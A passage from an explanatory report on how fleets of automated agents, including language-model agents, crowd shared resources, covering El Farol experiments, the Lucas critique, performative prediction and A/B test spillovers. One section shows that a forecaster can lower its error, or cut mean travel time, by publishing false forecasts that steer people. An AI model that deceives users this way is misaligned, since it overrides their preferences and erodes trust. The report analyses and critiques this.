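At the user equilibrium, 12 people take the main road and 6 take the side road, and every trip takes 30 units of time. The students earned more for shorter trips. In six sessions, they learned only their own travel time after each round, while in the other six they also learned the time on the other road.

On average, the side road carried 5.98 people with the limited feedback and 6.06 with the fuller feedback, almost exactly the equilibrium number. But the number kept fluctuating through all 200 rounds, with a standard deviation of 1.78 and 1.67 respectively. If everyone had randomised with the equilibrium probability, the standard deviation would have been 1.98, and people would have changed roads 72% more often than they did. The number probably varied slightly less than that because many students tended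 to stay on the same road. In every session, those who changed roads more often tended to earn less.

The students also reacted to their results in different ways. About 44% mostly changed roads after a bad trip. Another 14% mostly changed after a good trip, as people would if they expected a fast road to attract a crowd. The rest showed no clear pattern. The opposite reactions partly cancel out, like opposite strategies in the minority game, but a fleet whose machines all follow the same rule has no such variety.

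Selten and colleagues reproduced the main results with simulated players who all started with the same tendencies and learned only from their own payoffs. Chance gave the players different experiences, and their behavior gradually diverged. Identical agents can therefore become diverse, but this takes many rounds, and each agent must learn from its own experience instead of a common record.

### Language-model agents at the bar

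*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* also reports El Farol games played by three or four language-model agents, with room at the bar for one or two. Each of the 43 runs lasted 30 to 100 rounds. The prompt gave the number of players, the capacity and recent attendance, and often assigned a personality such as cautious or optimistic.

With four agents and room for two, groups of larger models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overcrowded the bar in 72.5% of rounds. Smaller models from the same companies did so in 53.8%, and agents tossing coins would have done so in 31.25%. Personality made an even bigger difference. With three agents and room for one, groups of cautious agents overcrowded the bar in 25% of rounds, trend-followers in 81% and optimists in 89%.

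Agents choosing independently could have produced these figures, although the researchers think similar reasoning made the agents act together. Four agents that each had an independent 0.74 probability of going would overcrowd the bar in about 72.5% of rounds. For three optimists, a probability of 0.8 would be enough. The agents may just have gone too often, which a designer could correct in each agent separately. The researchers acknowledge that the runs with larger and smaller models may have differed in other ways, so model size may not explain the gap.

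The server experiments by Ezaki and colleagues give clearer evidence. In their five-model comparison, nine agents with identical prompts again shared six places on server A and two on server B. GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent all or nearly all of their requests to A after seeing that it worked, and completed about six jobs per group. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent 147 of its 216 requests to B and completed only 4.88 jobs per group. No model reached the 7.40 jobs that independent random choice allows on average.

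The agents couldn't see one another's choices, so they weren't copying each other. In the study's final-round tests, the researchers could closely predict average completions by treating each choice as an independent draw from the same probabilities. The problem was that most models chose A with a probability close to 1.

Even agents that try to anticipate a crowd can all make the same mistake. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), from the same research group, found that a shared warning about other drivers pushed agents towards the same route and kept it congested.

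Copies of one model don't always act alike, though. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (2026) simulated 500 ride-hailing drivers, all running on the same model. Its index compares how often drivers in the same zone made the same move with how often they would have done so by choosing independently. Over a whole day, the excess was only about 0.02, or 0.04 to 0.05 when every driver could read the platform's rules. It was much higher at certain hours, such as the start of the day, when the fleet was badly positioned and many drivers headed the same way. Copies seem to herd mainly when they face the same situation and one option stands out.

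### Would a mixture of models do better?

Few studies directly compare copies of one model with mixed groups, but the server results suggest that mixing models helps only if they make different mistakes. A group of Luna, Sol, Haiku and Opus would still send nearly everything to A, even though the models come from two companies.

A group of six Haiku agents and three Gemini agents should do much better. If each behaved as it did in the experiment, the Haiku agents would fill A, and the Gemini agents would usually fill B. They would complete about 7.7 jobs on average, more than either model completed alone. This figure is calculated and has not been tested, and the mix would help only because the two models happen to have opposite biases.

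*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* reports a case in which diversity did harm. In the experiment, seven agents ran on small language models from three families (GPT-2, Pythia and OPT) and shared a resource whose capacity varied from one to six. When capacity was less than about half the number of agents, agents that used a mix of models and learned from their results overloaded the resource more often than the simplest population did. With more capacity, they almost never overloaded it.

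The study concludes that a city with seven electric vehicles and two charging stations should run "identical cheap firmware". But each agent in its simplest population made an independent random choice, with a probability equal to capacity divided by the number of agents, unlike copies of a language model that all make the same decision. The result is therefore evidence for independent randomisation when capacity is scarce, not for identical software in general.

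The same study shows why the size of like-minded groups matters. When its agents could sense one another, they typically split into groups of three, three and one. If the members of each group act together but the groups act independently, the variance of demand is proportional to the sum of the squared group sizes. That sum is 3² + 3² + 1² = 19, compared with 49 if all seven act together and 7 if they all act independently.

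### Can better reasoning solve the problem?

A more capable agent may work out that two of nine agents should choose server B, but it won't know from that whether to be one of the two. If its copies have the same information and reason the same way, they all reach the same answer. Arthur likewise expected that more intelligent forecasting rules wouldn't change his results in any important way.

A recent experiment seems to contradict this. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models by having two copies of each play single-round games without communicating. They told the copies that they were running the same model. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for the least favourable symmetric equilibrium. In games that required the copies to choose differently, several smaller models, such as Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5,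 but GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86.

The researchers write that the copies had nothing to tell them apart, but they call them Player 1 and Player 2 when describing their method. If the prompts included those labels, a capable model could have used them to divide the roles. That would explain the high score without requiring identically placed copies to reason their way to different answers. In larger games with four to six agents, most of the models did worse than equilibrium when sharing a congested resource, but the researchers left out Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash because of the cost.

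Once agents differ in some way, better reasoning can help them use the difference. When Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent its own unexplained random number between 0 and 1, Sol's average rose from 6.00 to 7.50 jobs. Sol never chose B when its number was below 0.7, but chose B in 44 of the 66 cases when the number was higher. B therefore received about a fifth of all requests, close to the two in nine it could serve. In the five-model comparison, private numbers also raised Gemini's average from 4.88 to 7.42, but Luna and Haiku still chose A almost every time.

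Haiku could spread out when the researchers told it how. In another test, they instructed agents with numbers below 0.22 to choose B and let the others decide. Haiku's average rose from 6.00 to 7.33 jobs, but Luna's fell from 6.25 to 5.25 because many of the others also chose B.

A language model's output is usually somewhat random, but this is a poor substitute for a private random number. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) notes that language-model agents struggle to follow randomised strategies reliably without extra mechanisms. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026), Ezaki and colleagues tested groups of four agents, each meant to take part with a probability of one third. They found that agents that shared an identifier all made the same choice, while those with private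 random numbers did almost as well as truly independent agents.

Memory helps if agents remember different things, as Selten and colleagues' simulated drivers did. A shared record can do the opposite. In the earlier control test, all the rejected agents moved to server B together because they saw the same request counts. Repeated play may also encourage restraint. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that agents sharing network resources tended to cooperate when their prompts covered several rounds and made clear that one agent's gain needn't be another's loss. The paper cautions that this result depends on the prompt and the model.

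Agents that can communicate could agree on who goes where, but conversation alone may not prevent crowding. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), 20 agents could move around and talk to one another. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* reports that these agents formed social groups and that attendance settled slightly above the bar's limit.

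## Why data from before deployment misleads: the Lucas critique and performative prediction

Developers build forecasts and rules from past records, such as journey times on a road or recoveries in a share price. If few machines were acting on those records at the time, the records describe conditions that a fleet will change. Economists studied this problem in the 1970s, when governments used statistical models to choose policies. Machine-learning researchers have since worked out when repeatedly correcting a misleading forecast fixes it and when it only makes the forecast swing back and forth.

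### Parameters that change with the policy

The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), criticised models in which the economy moves from one period to the next according to

*y*<sub>t+1</sub> = *F*(*y*<sub>t</sub>, *x*<sub>t</sub>, θ, *e*<sub>t</sub>).

Here *y*<sub>t</sub> is the state of the economy in period *t*, *x*<sub>t</sub> is government policy, such as a tax rate, and *e*<sub>t</sub> stands for random shocks. The parameters θ describe how people behave, for example how much of an extra dollar they spend. Economists estimated θ from past records, put a different policy *x* into the equation and calculated the result.

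Lucas objected that people's behaviour depends partly on what they expect the government to do. If λ is the rule by which the government sets its policy, the parameters depend on that rule, and the equation becomes

*y*<sub>t+1</sub> = *F*(*y*<sub>t</sub>, *x*<sub>t</sub>, θ(λ), *e*<sub>t</sub>).

A new rule affects the economy both directly and by changing people's behaviour. Records made under the old rule contain only the old behaviour. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

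One of his examples is the Phillips curve, the observation that unemployment tends to be low when inflation is high. Some economists concluded that a government could keep unemployment low for good by accepting higher inflation. Lucas explained the pattern with producers who see the price of their own goods but not the general price level. When their price rises, they can't tell whether demand for their goods has grown, which would be a reason to produce more, or whether all prices have risen, which wouldn't. They therefore produce more whenever inflation is unexpectedly high. In simplified form,

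output gap = *k*(inflation − expected inflation), with *k* = *a*τ²/(σ² + τ²).

The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level, and *a* measures how strongly producers respond to a better price for their own goods. The variance τ² measures how much individual prices move relative to one another, and σ² measures how unpredictable the general price level is.

Suppose *a* is 1, the two variances are equal and everyone expects 2% inflation. Then *k* is 0.5, and output is 1% above normal in a year with 4% inflation and 1% below normal in a year with none. An economist would find a steady relation between inflation and output in these records and might advise the government to aim for 4% inflation every year. But once producers expect 4%, the output gap is 0.5 × (4 − 4) = 0. If the new policy also makes inflation more erratic, so that σ² triples, *k* falls to 0.25, and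 an unexpected rise in inflation has half its former effect on output.

Old records can also make a policy look weaker than it is. Lucas considered a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Economists had estimated its effect as if firms expected every credit to be permanent, but a firm that expects a credit to end soon has a reason to buy now. He calculated that a credit that typically disappears for five years and returns for one has about 4.5 times the estimated effect, though he thought more realistic delays would reduce that figure somewhat.

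### From government policy to fleets

For a fleet, the adoption share *m* plays much the same role as λ. At the fork with separate roads, the side road takes 30 + 40*m* minutes. In a trial where the share varied between 0 and 1%, the time would change by at most 24 seconds, which ordinary daily variation would hide. A developer could have years of accurate records from such a trial and still learn almost nothing about how much the side road slows as adoption rises.

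This is a simpler problem than the one Lucas described. An engineer who had measured the side road at many values of *m* could allow for the slowdown in a model with fixed parameters. Lucas's argument applies when others change their rules because of the fleet. If villagers start leaving home earlier, or a rival company reprograms its cars, even a careful estimate of 30 + 40*m* stops being correct. Dip buyers face both problems, since their orders raise the price directly and other traders may change their strategies in response.

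Lucas acknowledged that the old models made good short-term forecasts, partly because forecasters kept adjusting them to correct for recent errors. Machine-learning engineers do something similar when they retrain a model on new data. A navigation company that retrains its model every week may predict next week's traffic well while its fleet grows slowly, but that success is weak evidence about what would happen if the company doubled its fleet in a month.

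### How often the critique matters

Economists have long disagreed about the critique's practical importance. Keynesian economists tested whether policy changes had altered people's behaviour, and doubted that such changes in behaviour explained why unemployment and inflation rose together in the 1970s. In 1996 the economist Stanley Fischer remarked that econometricians routinely acknowledged the critique but then claimed that it didn't apply to their work or that they had already dealt with it.

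Lucas wrote that his conclusion was "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasting. He also thought economists could predict how people would respond to a new rule if the government announced it and people understood it. He argued mainly against using old records to compare policies that people had never experienced.

Herschel Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, credits Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon with showing that the alternative method Lucas and Thomas Sargent proposed is itself open to the Lucas critique. Roughly, people with rational expectations would already allow for the chance that the government will change its rule, so an economist can't treat the change as a complete break with the past. A fleet's rivals may likewise be preparing for its next software update.

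The critique probably applies more strongly to fleets than to many government policies, because a fleet can move much further from the conditions in the records. A central bank that changes its interest rate by a quarter of a point stays close to past experience, but a company that goes from ten test cars to several thousand moves far from it, as Germany did when it expanded solar power.

### When a public forecast can still come true

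In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible, because people would act on them and change the outcome. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) showed that this was too pessimistic, as did Herbert Simon in the same year. The paper distinguished a private forecast, which can't affect events because nobody else sees it, from a public one, which can.

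Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in the survey *Performative Prediction*, give a simple version of the proof. Let *R*(*f*) be the outcome after the publication of a forecast *f*. The forecast comes true if

*f* = *R*(*f*).

Suppose the forecast and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, like a candidate's share of the vote. If the forecast is 0, the outcome can't be lower, and if the forecast is 1, the outcome can't be higher. If *R* is continuous, meaning it has no jumps, the gap between outcome and forecast must be zero for some forecast from 0 to 1, and publishing that forecast makes it come true.

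The El Farol bar breaks this condition because attendance jumps from 100 to 0 when a shared forecast reaches 60. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

Even if a correct forecast exists, it may be hard to find. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know the whole function *R*, including how far people will believe the forecast. Each degree of belief has a different correct forecast.

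His own model gives a more hopeful result for traffic, because people in it revise their expectations after each mistake. Some are "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a jam. Others are "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. When a significant proportion of people are hermits, behaviour settles at a stable equilibrium. A forecaster who can predict that equilibrium privately can then announce it and still be correct, without knowing how many people will believe the forecast.

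### Retraining a forecast for a shortcut

An invented example shows how a developer might look for a correct forecast by trial and error. A main road always takes 40 minutes, and every driver sees a forecast of *f* minutes for a shortcut. The share of drivers who take the shortcut is

*s* = (40 − *f*)/20,

kept between 0 and 1. Drivers would respond in this way if some took the shortcut to save a single minute while others needed to save as many as 20, with the rest spread evenly in between. The shortcut then takes 20 + *bs* minutes, where *b* is the delay when everyone uses it.

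Before the launch, nobody uses the shortcut, and its recorded travel time is 20 minutes. The developer publishes this figure as the first forecast, then updates the forecast each day to the latest measured time.

| Day | Forecast, *b* = 10 | Measured time | Forecast, *b* = 30 | Measured time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| 2 | 30 | 25 | 50 | 20 |
| 3 | 25 | 27.5 | 20 | 50 |
| 4 | 27.5 | 26.25 | 50 | 20 |

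With *b* = 10, *R*(*f*) = 40 − *f*/2, and the forecasts settle near 26.7 minutes, where they are accurate. With *b* = 30, *R*(*f*) = 80 − 1.5*f* as long as the forecast is between 20 and 40. A forecast of 32 would be accurate, because 40% of drivers would then take the shortcut and the trip would take them 32 minutes. But the retrained forecast alternates between 20 and 50 forever. One day everyone spends 50 minutes on the shortcut, and the next day everyone spends 40 minutes on the main road while the shortcut is empty. The average trip takes 45 minutes, five more than if the shortcut didn't exist.

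The developer's data are only a day old and perfectly accurate, but each measurement reflects what happened under the previous forecast. Even a forecast that started at 32.1 wouldn't settle at 32, because the error would grow by half each day until the large swings returned.

### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) developed a general theory of such problems in an earlier paper, also titled *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it changes the outcome it is meant to predict. In their notation, θ stands for the parameters of the deployed model, not for people's behaviour as it does in Lucas's equation. In the shortcut example, θ is the forecast *f*.

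The theory's central concept is the distribution map, written *D*(θ). For each model θ, it gives the distribution of the data that would result from deploying that model. If ℓ(*z*; θ) is the model's loss, or error, on a data point *z*, then its performative risk is

PR(θ) = E<sub>*z*∼*D*(θ)</sub> ℓ(*z*; θ).

This is the average loss on the data that the model's own deployment produces. The model with the lowest performative risk is performatively optimal.

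A model θ<sub>PS</sub> is performatively stable if it is the best fit to its own data:

θ<sub>PS</sub> = arg min<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>*z*∼*D*(θ<sub>PS</sub>)</sub> ℓ(*z*; θ).

"Arg min" means the value of θ that makes the expression smallest. The data on the right come from θ<sub>PS</sub> even when the formula compares θ<sub>PS</sub> with another model, so the comparison is like a single-agent test.

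That makes stability much easier to check than optimality. A developer can test for stability by fitting a new model to current data and seeing whether it does better than the old one. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that confirming a model is optimal would require knowing how every other possible model would perform on the data its own deployment would produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data it produces never contradict it, even if a better model exists.

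Repeated retraining fits each new model to the data produced by the last one:

θ<sub>t+1</sub> = arg min<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>*z*∼*D*(θ<sub>t</sub>)</sub> ℓ(*z*; θ).

Perdomo and colleagues proved that this converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

- The sensitivity ε limits how much the data change when the model changes. If two models differ by one unit, the distributions of their data differ by at most ε units. The distance between two distributions is the average distance that probability would have to move to turn one into the other.
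- The smoothness constant β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the data or the model change. A smaller β means that a shift in the data has less effect on which model fits best.
- The strong convexity constant γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. A larger γ means that the loss rises more steeply on either side of the best model, so a shift in the data moves that model less.

Retraining two models, each on the data its own deployment produces, multiplies the distance between them by at most εβ/γ. When this factor is below 1, each retraining brings the model closer to the stable one.

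In the shortcut example, suppose the loss is the squared error (*y* − *f*)², where *y* is the measured time. Its slope with respect to the forecast is 2(*f* − *y*), so β and γ are both 2 and the condition becomes ε < 1. A one-minute change in the forecast changes the travel time by up to *b*/20 minutes, so ε is 0.5 when *b* = 10 and 1.5 when *b* = 30. The behaviour changes at *b* = 20, where ε = 1.

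Retraining can sometimes converge even when the condition fails. But Perdomo and colleagues showed that if any one of their assumptions is dropped, retraining never converges in some cases. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below a half and 0 otherwise. Because the response jumps, as at El Farol, no forecast is stable, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1.

### Accurate forecasts that are not the best

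An accurate forecast doesn't necessarily minimize the mean trip time. With *b* = 30, the mean trip takes 40 − 20*s* + 30*s*² minutes, which is lowest when a third of drivers take the shortcut. When the forecast is an accurate 32 minutes, 40% take it. To reduce that share to a third, the developer would have to publish a false forecast of 33.3 minutes.

| Published forecast | Share on the shortcut | Actual time there (min) | Mean trip (min) |
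|---|---|---|---|
| 32, accurate | 40% | 32 | 36.8 |
| 33.3, false but believed | 33% | 30 | 36.7 |
| 33.3, after drivers learn to subtract 3.3 | 50% | 35 | 37.5 |

The false forecast saves an average of only eight seconds, and only while drivers believe it. Once they learn that the shortcut is 3.3 minutes faster than advertised, they read a forecast of 33.3 minutes as 30 and crowd onto it. The mean trip is then longer than with the accurate forecast. The Lucas critique applies again, because the developer estimated drivers' responses under honest forecasts and then changed the policy. Lucas concluded that policymakers who want to predict how citizens will respond must take those citizens into their confidence.

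Mean travel time also leaves out what drivers want. With *b* = 10, a false forecast of 20 minutes gives the shortest mean trip by sending everyone to the shortcut. The mean falls from 31.1 minutes to 30, but half the drivers would have stayed on the main road if they had known the shortcut would take 30. A developer who minimises mean travel time would override those drivers' preferences without telling them.

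Google's street experiment steered traffic in a similar way, by treating busy segments as slower than they were. But an app can use adjusted travel times to choose a route without showing drivers false travel times, so steering traffic doesn't require deception.

A false forecast can score better than an accurate one, even if the developer cares only about accuracy. In an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, a video platform estimates the probability *p* that a viewer will watch a recommended video. Videos with higher estimates get a better place on the page, so the real probability rises with the estimate. Suppose it equals 0.6 + 0.2*p*. An estimate of 75% is then accurate, because 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.75, and its average squared error is 0.1875. An estimate of 83.3% is false, because the viewer then watches only 76.7% of the time, but its average squared error is slightly lower,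 at 0.1833.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain such results by dividing the performative risk into two parts. A model can reduce its error by fitting the current data better, which they call learning, or by changing the data, which they call steering. On the data produced by the accurate estimate, the false estimate has the larger error, at 0.1944. Publishing the false estimate makes viewers more predictable and lowers its error by 0.0111, which more than makes up for the worse fit.

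Proper scoring rules, such as squared error, don't prevent this. When the outcome is fixed, forecasters get the best expected score under these rules by reporting what they believe. *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* examines what happens when the forecaster's belief depends on the prediction itself. As the video example shows, the same rules may then reward exaggeration.

One way to require honesty is to require calibrated forecasts, meaning, for example, that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster can always learn to make approximately calibrated predictions, even if a small change in a prediction can make the outcome jump. The forecaster may have to choose among forecasts at random, and the proof assumes that predictions affect only the outcome, not the other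 information they are based on.

Perdomo also proved that calibrated forecasts can be very poor. Suppose all of a bank's depositors withdraw their money if the published chance of a run is above 50%, causing the bank to fail, and the bank survives if the figure is below 50%. At exactly 50%, the two outcomes are equally likely. A forecast of 50% is perfectly calibrated, but its average squared error of 0.25 is the largest of any forecast. A forecast of zero would also come true, and the bank would survive. When several forecasts would come true, the forecaster needs a criterion besides honesty to choose which to publish.

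### Several companies retraining at once

In traffic, several companies usually learn from the same roads. Narang and colleagues (2023) extended the theory to this case, which they call multiplayer performative prediction. Company *i* has its own model θ<sup>i</sup> and sees data from a distribution that depends on everyone's models:

*z*<sup>i</sup> ∼ *D*<sup>i</sup>(θ<sup>1</sup>, …, θ<sup>n</sup>).

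Each company may then wrongly conclude that its retraining is safe. Suppose two apps each serve half of the drivers in the shortcut example, with *b* = 30. If one app changes its forecast by one minute while the other's stays fixed, the travel time changes by only 0.75 minutes, so the app's retraining converges in a test. But when both apps retrain every day, they measure the same road and make the same correction, and a one-minute change in both forecasts changes the travel time by 1.5 minutes. Their forecasts alternate between 20 and 50, as a single app's did.

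If the apps retrain on alternate days instead, the second app responds to traffic that already reflects the first app's correction, and their forecasts eventually settle at 32. Rival companies could do this by agreeing on a timetable, without sharing data or models.

Smaller corrections help too. If both apps move their forecasts only halfway towards the latest measurement each day, the forecasts go from 20 to 35, then 31.25, then 32.2. In this example, the forecasts eventually match the measurements if each correction covers less than 80% of the gap between them.

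Georgios Piliouras and Fang-Yi Yu (2022) studied several forecasters predicting the same outcome and also found that caution helped. In the settings they analysed, small enough updates led to a stable and optimal outcome, while larger updates could cause instability and eventually chaos. In a chaotic system, two almost identical starting points lead to completely different paths, even without randomness. The shortcut forecast alternates between two known values, but a chaotic forecast would never repeat, so its past swings would be a poor guide to the next one.

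A shared forecast can also help a group, as Kakade and Foster (2008) found in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*. In their model, all players choose their best action using the same public prediction, which comes from an algorithm that satisfies a weak form of calibration. Over time, the frequencies of their combined choices approach a mixture of Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing only their own action. The equivalent on roads is a user equilibrium, in which trips can still be longer than necessary.

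### Learning from the whole history

Two studies from 2026 show ways to reach a stable result even when feedback is strong. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo consider no-regret learning. A method has no regret if, over time, its average loss becomes no worse than that of the best single model chosen with hindsight. Many standard methods have this property, including some forms of gradient descent, which improves a model in small steps.

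Farina and Perdomo proved that if a no-regret method produces models θ<sub>1</sub> to θ<sub>T</sub>, then picking one of them at random for each prediction is approximately stable. The shortfall is at most

Regret<sub>T</sub>/*T*,

where Regret<sub>T</sub> is the method's total extra loss after *T* rounds. Because this total grows more slowly than *T*, the shortfall goes to zero. The proof places no limit on how strongly or abruptly the environment responds. This avoids the main difficulty with single models, since a stable one may not exist and, even when one does, it may be extremely hard to compute.

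A mixture is stable when no single model would have done better on average on the same data. Alternating between forecasts of 20 and 50 minutes fails this test, because each forecast is wrong by 30 minutes, while a constant forecast of 35 would have been wrong by 15 on the same measurements.

Retraining on the entire history, instead of only the latest data, is one method that can satisfy the theorem. In the shortcut example with *b* = 30, suppose each forecast is the average of all measurements so far, starting with the reading of 20. The forecasts go from 20 to 35, 32.5 and 32.2, and settle at 32. Averaging works because each new measurement changes the forecast less than the one before.

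However, the history should not include too much data from before the launch. If the developer starts with 1,000 days of records showing 20 minutes, the forecast barely moves after the first bad day, and drivers keep crowding onto the shortcut. The forecast takes about 1,700 days, more than four and a half years, to come within a minute of 32. The old records make the forecast less accurate because they describe traffic without the app, even though older data usually make an average more reliable.

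The second study offers a faster method if the feedback has a simple form. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that the outcome is the sum of a part that doesn't depend on the model and a fixed multiple of the prediction. Two retraining steps are then enough to work out the multiple and calculate the stable forecast. Suppose the shortcut forecast goes from 30 to 35 and then to 27.5. The second change is −1.5 times the first, so the stable forecast is

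(35 + 1.5 × 30)/(1 + 1.5) = 32.

The method works only if the response is a straight line. If the developer starts with the forecasts 20, 50 and 20, the same calculation gives 35, because the share of drivers can't fall below zero once the forecast exceeds 40.

Hardt also shows that a penalty on large predictions can make retraining converge even when the feedback is strong. If the penalty halves each new forecast in the example, retraining settles at 22.9 minutes, but the shortcut then takes 45.7, so publishing the penalised forecast would give drivers a steady but false number. A developer who knows the strength of the feedback can still calculate the accurate forecast from the penalised one.

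### Where real fleets depart from the theory

As Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, the basic theory assumes that the environment has no memory and responds to each model as if that model were the first. But drivers who have spent a week in queues may stop trusting the app, so the same forecast would then have a different effect. Likewise, a fund that had to sell its shares in August 2007 couldn't recover its losses by correcting its model. Farina and Perdomo extend their results to data that depend on all past models, which covers some of these cases.

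Fixed thresholds violate the assumption that outcomes respond smoothly to predictions. Farina and Perdomo describe schools in Wisconsin that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. The graduation rate jumps at that cutoff, so no finite ε bounds the effect of a small change in the prediction. The German inverters that all switched off at 50.2 Hz responded just as abruptly.

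Retraining also requires data from failures. In the shortcut example with *b* = 30, the first forecast adds ten minutes to every driver's trip, which a city can tolerate for a day. A grid operator can't let a rule cause several blackouts while engineers correct it. Failures may also be too rare to appear in the data. A robotaxi's rule for requesting help could be performatively stable on thousands of ordinary days, but data from those days wouldn't show how it performs during a power cut across a third of the city.

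Finally, a fleet can grow while its models are learning. In the shortcut example, *b* rises with the number of drivers who see the forecast. If it starts at 10, daily retraining makes errors die out within days. As the app gains users, *b* rises towards 20 and errors take longer to disappear. Once it passes 20, the same retraining software makes small errors grow until the forecast swings back and forth. Months of accurate forecasts from the smaller fleet would have given little warning of this.

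## Designing and testing a goal for the whole fleet

Designers need to test how a rule performs when a larger share of machines follows it than does now. If the tests reveal a problem, designers can make the machines act at different times, charge for the delay each one causes, assign routes centrally or train the machines to allow for one another.

### Simulating rising adoption

The easiest test is to repeat a simulation at adoption shares from 0 to 100%, as Cornacchia and colleagues did with navigation services. At each share, the designer should compare followers with non-followers, which gives *g*, and compare the result for everyone with the result at 0%.

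The second comparison matters at the fork with merging roads, where the average trip is longer than before at every share above zero, so a company that kept expanding until it lost its advantage would have slowed traffic from the start.

The simulated share has to include rivals' machines, and the designer should repeat the runs in heavy demand and in rare conditions such as a power cut. A simulation puts nobody at risk, but it depends on assumptions about how other people behave, which largely explain why the I-210 and Florence models disagreed. A trial in the real environment can check those assumptions.

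### Why randomising individual machines misleads

The usual trial is an A/B test, in which a company gives a new rule to randomly chosen machines and compares them with the rest. Let *T*(*m*) be the average result for machines with the new rule when a share *m* follows it, and *C*(*m*) the average for the others. An A/B test measures

*T*(*m*) − *C*(*m*),

which is *g*(*m*). The company wants to know

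*T*(1) − *C*(0),

the effect of replacing the old rule everywhere. The two are equal if nobody's result depends on how many others follow the rule. In a shared environment they can be very different, because the new rule also changes *C*. Statisticians call the change from *C*(0) to *C*(*m*) a spillover.

Spang, Hannan and colleagues (2021), in *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks*, demonstrated this with ten applications sharing an internet link of 10 gigabits per second. The software they used divides a busy link about equally among connections, so an application that opens two connections gets twice as much capacity as one that opens a single connection. With exactly equal division, the speeds would be:

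| Applications with two connections | Speed of each (Gb/s) | Speed of each of the others (Gb/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.82 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 1.05 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 1.00 | – |

In the lab, too, an A/B test would have shown that applications with two connections were twice as fast as those with one, whatever share of the applications had two. But when all ten applications opened two connections, they were no faster than when all had one, and the proportion of data they had to resend tripled. An A/B test would not have shown this increase, because both groups shared the same crowded link and lost data at the same rate.

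An A/B test can also make a useful rule look bad. The researchers tested pacing, in which a computer sends data in a steady stream instead of bursts. Paced connections were 50% slower than unpaced ones in every test, but when all connections used pacing, speeds didn't fall and the computers resent much less data. The researchers also tested BBR and Cubic, two programs for managing congestion. Each looked much faster than the other when only a tenth of connections used it, but speeds were the same whether every connection used BBR or every connection used Cubic. A company could therefore switch from one to the other after a successful A/B test, then run a second test that favoured switching back.

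### Randomising whole areas or days

A company can measure *T*(1) − *C*(0), the effect of applying a rule to everyone instead of no one, by applying the rule to nearly everyone in one area and almost nobody in a similar one. Spang and colleagues did this with Netflix, which had limited the data rate of its videos in 2020 to relieve the internet during the pandemic. The limit reduced congestion, but an A/B test suggested it made connections 5% slower.

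Netflix had two similar links to the same internet provider, both congested at peak hours. For five days, it limited 95% of video sessions on one link and 5% on the other, about 14 million sessions in total. On each link, limited sessions were again about 5% slower than unlimited ones. But limited sessions on the first link were 12% faster than unlimited sessions on the second, because the limit had freed capacity for everyone on the first link. The few unlimited sessions there benefited most and were 16% faster than unlimited sessions on the second link.

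Suitable pairs of links are hard to find. Only these two qualified among thousands of Netflix links, and even they differed in how often videos paused to load.

A switchback test needs only one area. The company applies the rule to nearly all machines there on randomly chosen days and to few or none on the others. Google's street experiment also compared different days in the same cities. Spang and colleagues reconstructed a switchback test by taking data from one link on some days and the other link on the rest. The test's estimates were close to those from the full comparison. Comparing the days before and after a change was less accurate for some measures, including speed, partly because people use the internet differently at weekends.

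A switchback test exposes everyone in the area to a rule that might do harm, so the area should be small and isolated. Each day also counts as roughly one observation, however many machines take part. If one day's effects carry over into the next, the company needs longer periods and gets fewer observations. Even a test that alternates days for a month can miss slower responses, such as villagers changing their working hours or a rival rewriting its software.

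### Random delays and longer waits

Some failures happen only because machines act at the same moment. When a server fails, its clients (the programs that use it) try to reconnect. For one client, the best rule is to retry often, so that it reconnects as soon as the server recovers.

Suppose 1,000 clients all retry together every second. The restarted server can accept 100 a second, and rejecting a client takes a tenth as much work as accepting one. If the server has to answer every request, rejecting all 1,000 clients uses its full capacity, and it accepts none. The clients retry a second later, and the server never recovers, even though the original fault has gone.

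Under a rule called exponential backoff, each client doubles its wait after every failure, for example from 1 second to 2, 4 and 8. This isn't enough by itself, because all 1,000 clients still arrive together, only less often. Each client also has to retry at a random moment within the waiting period. If those moments spread out evenly, the clients reconnect as follows:

| Waiting period | Clients retrying | Retries per second | Clients accepted |
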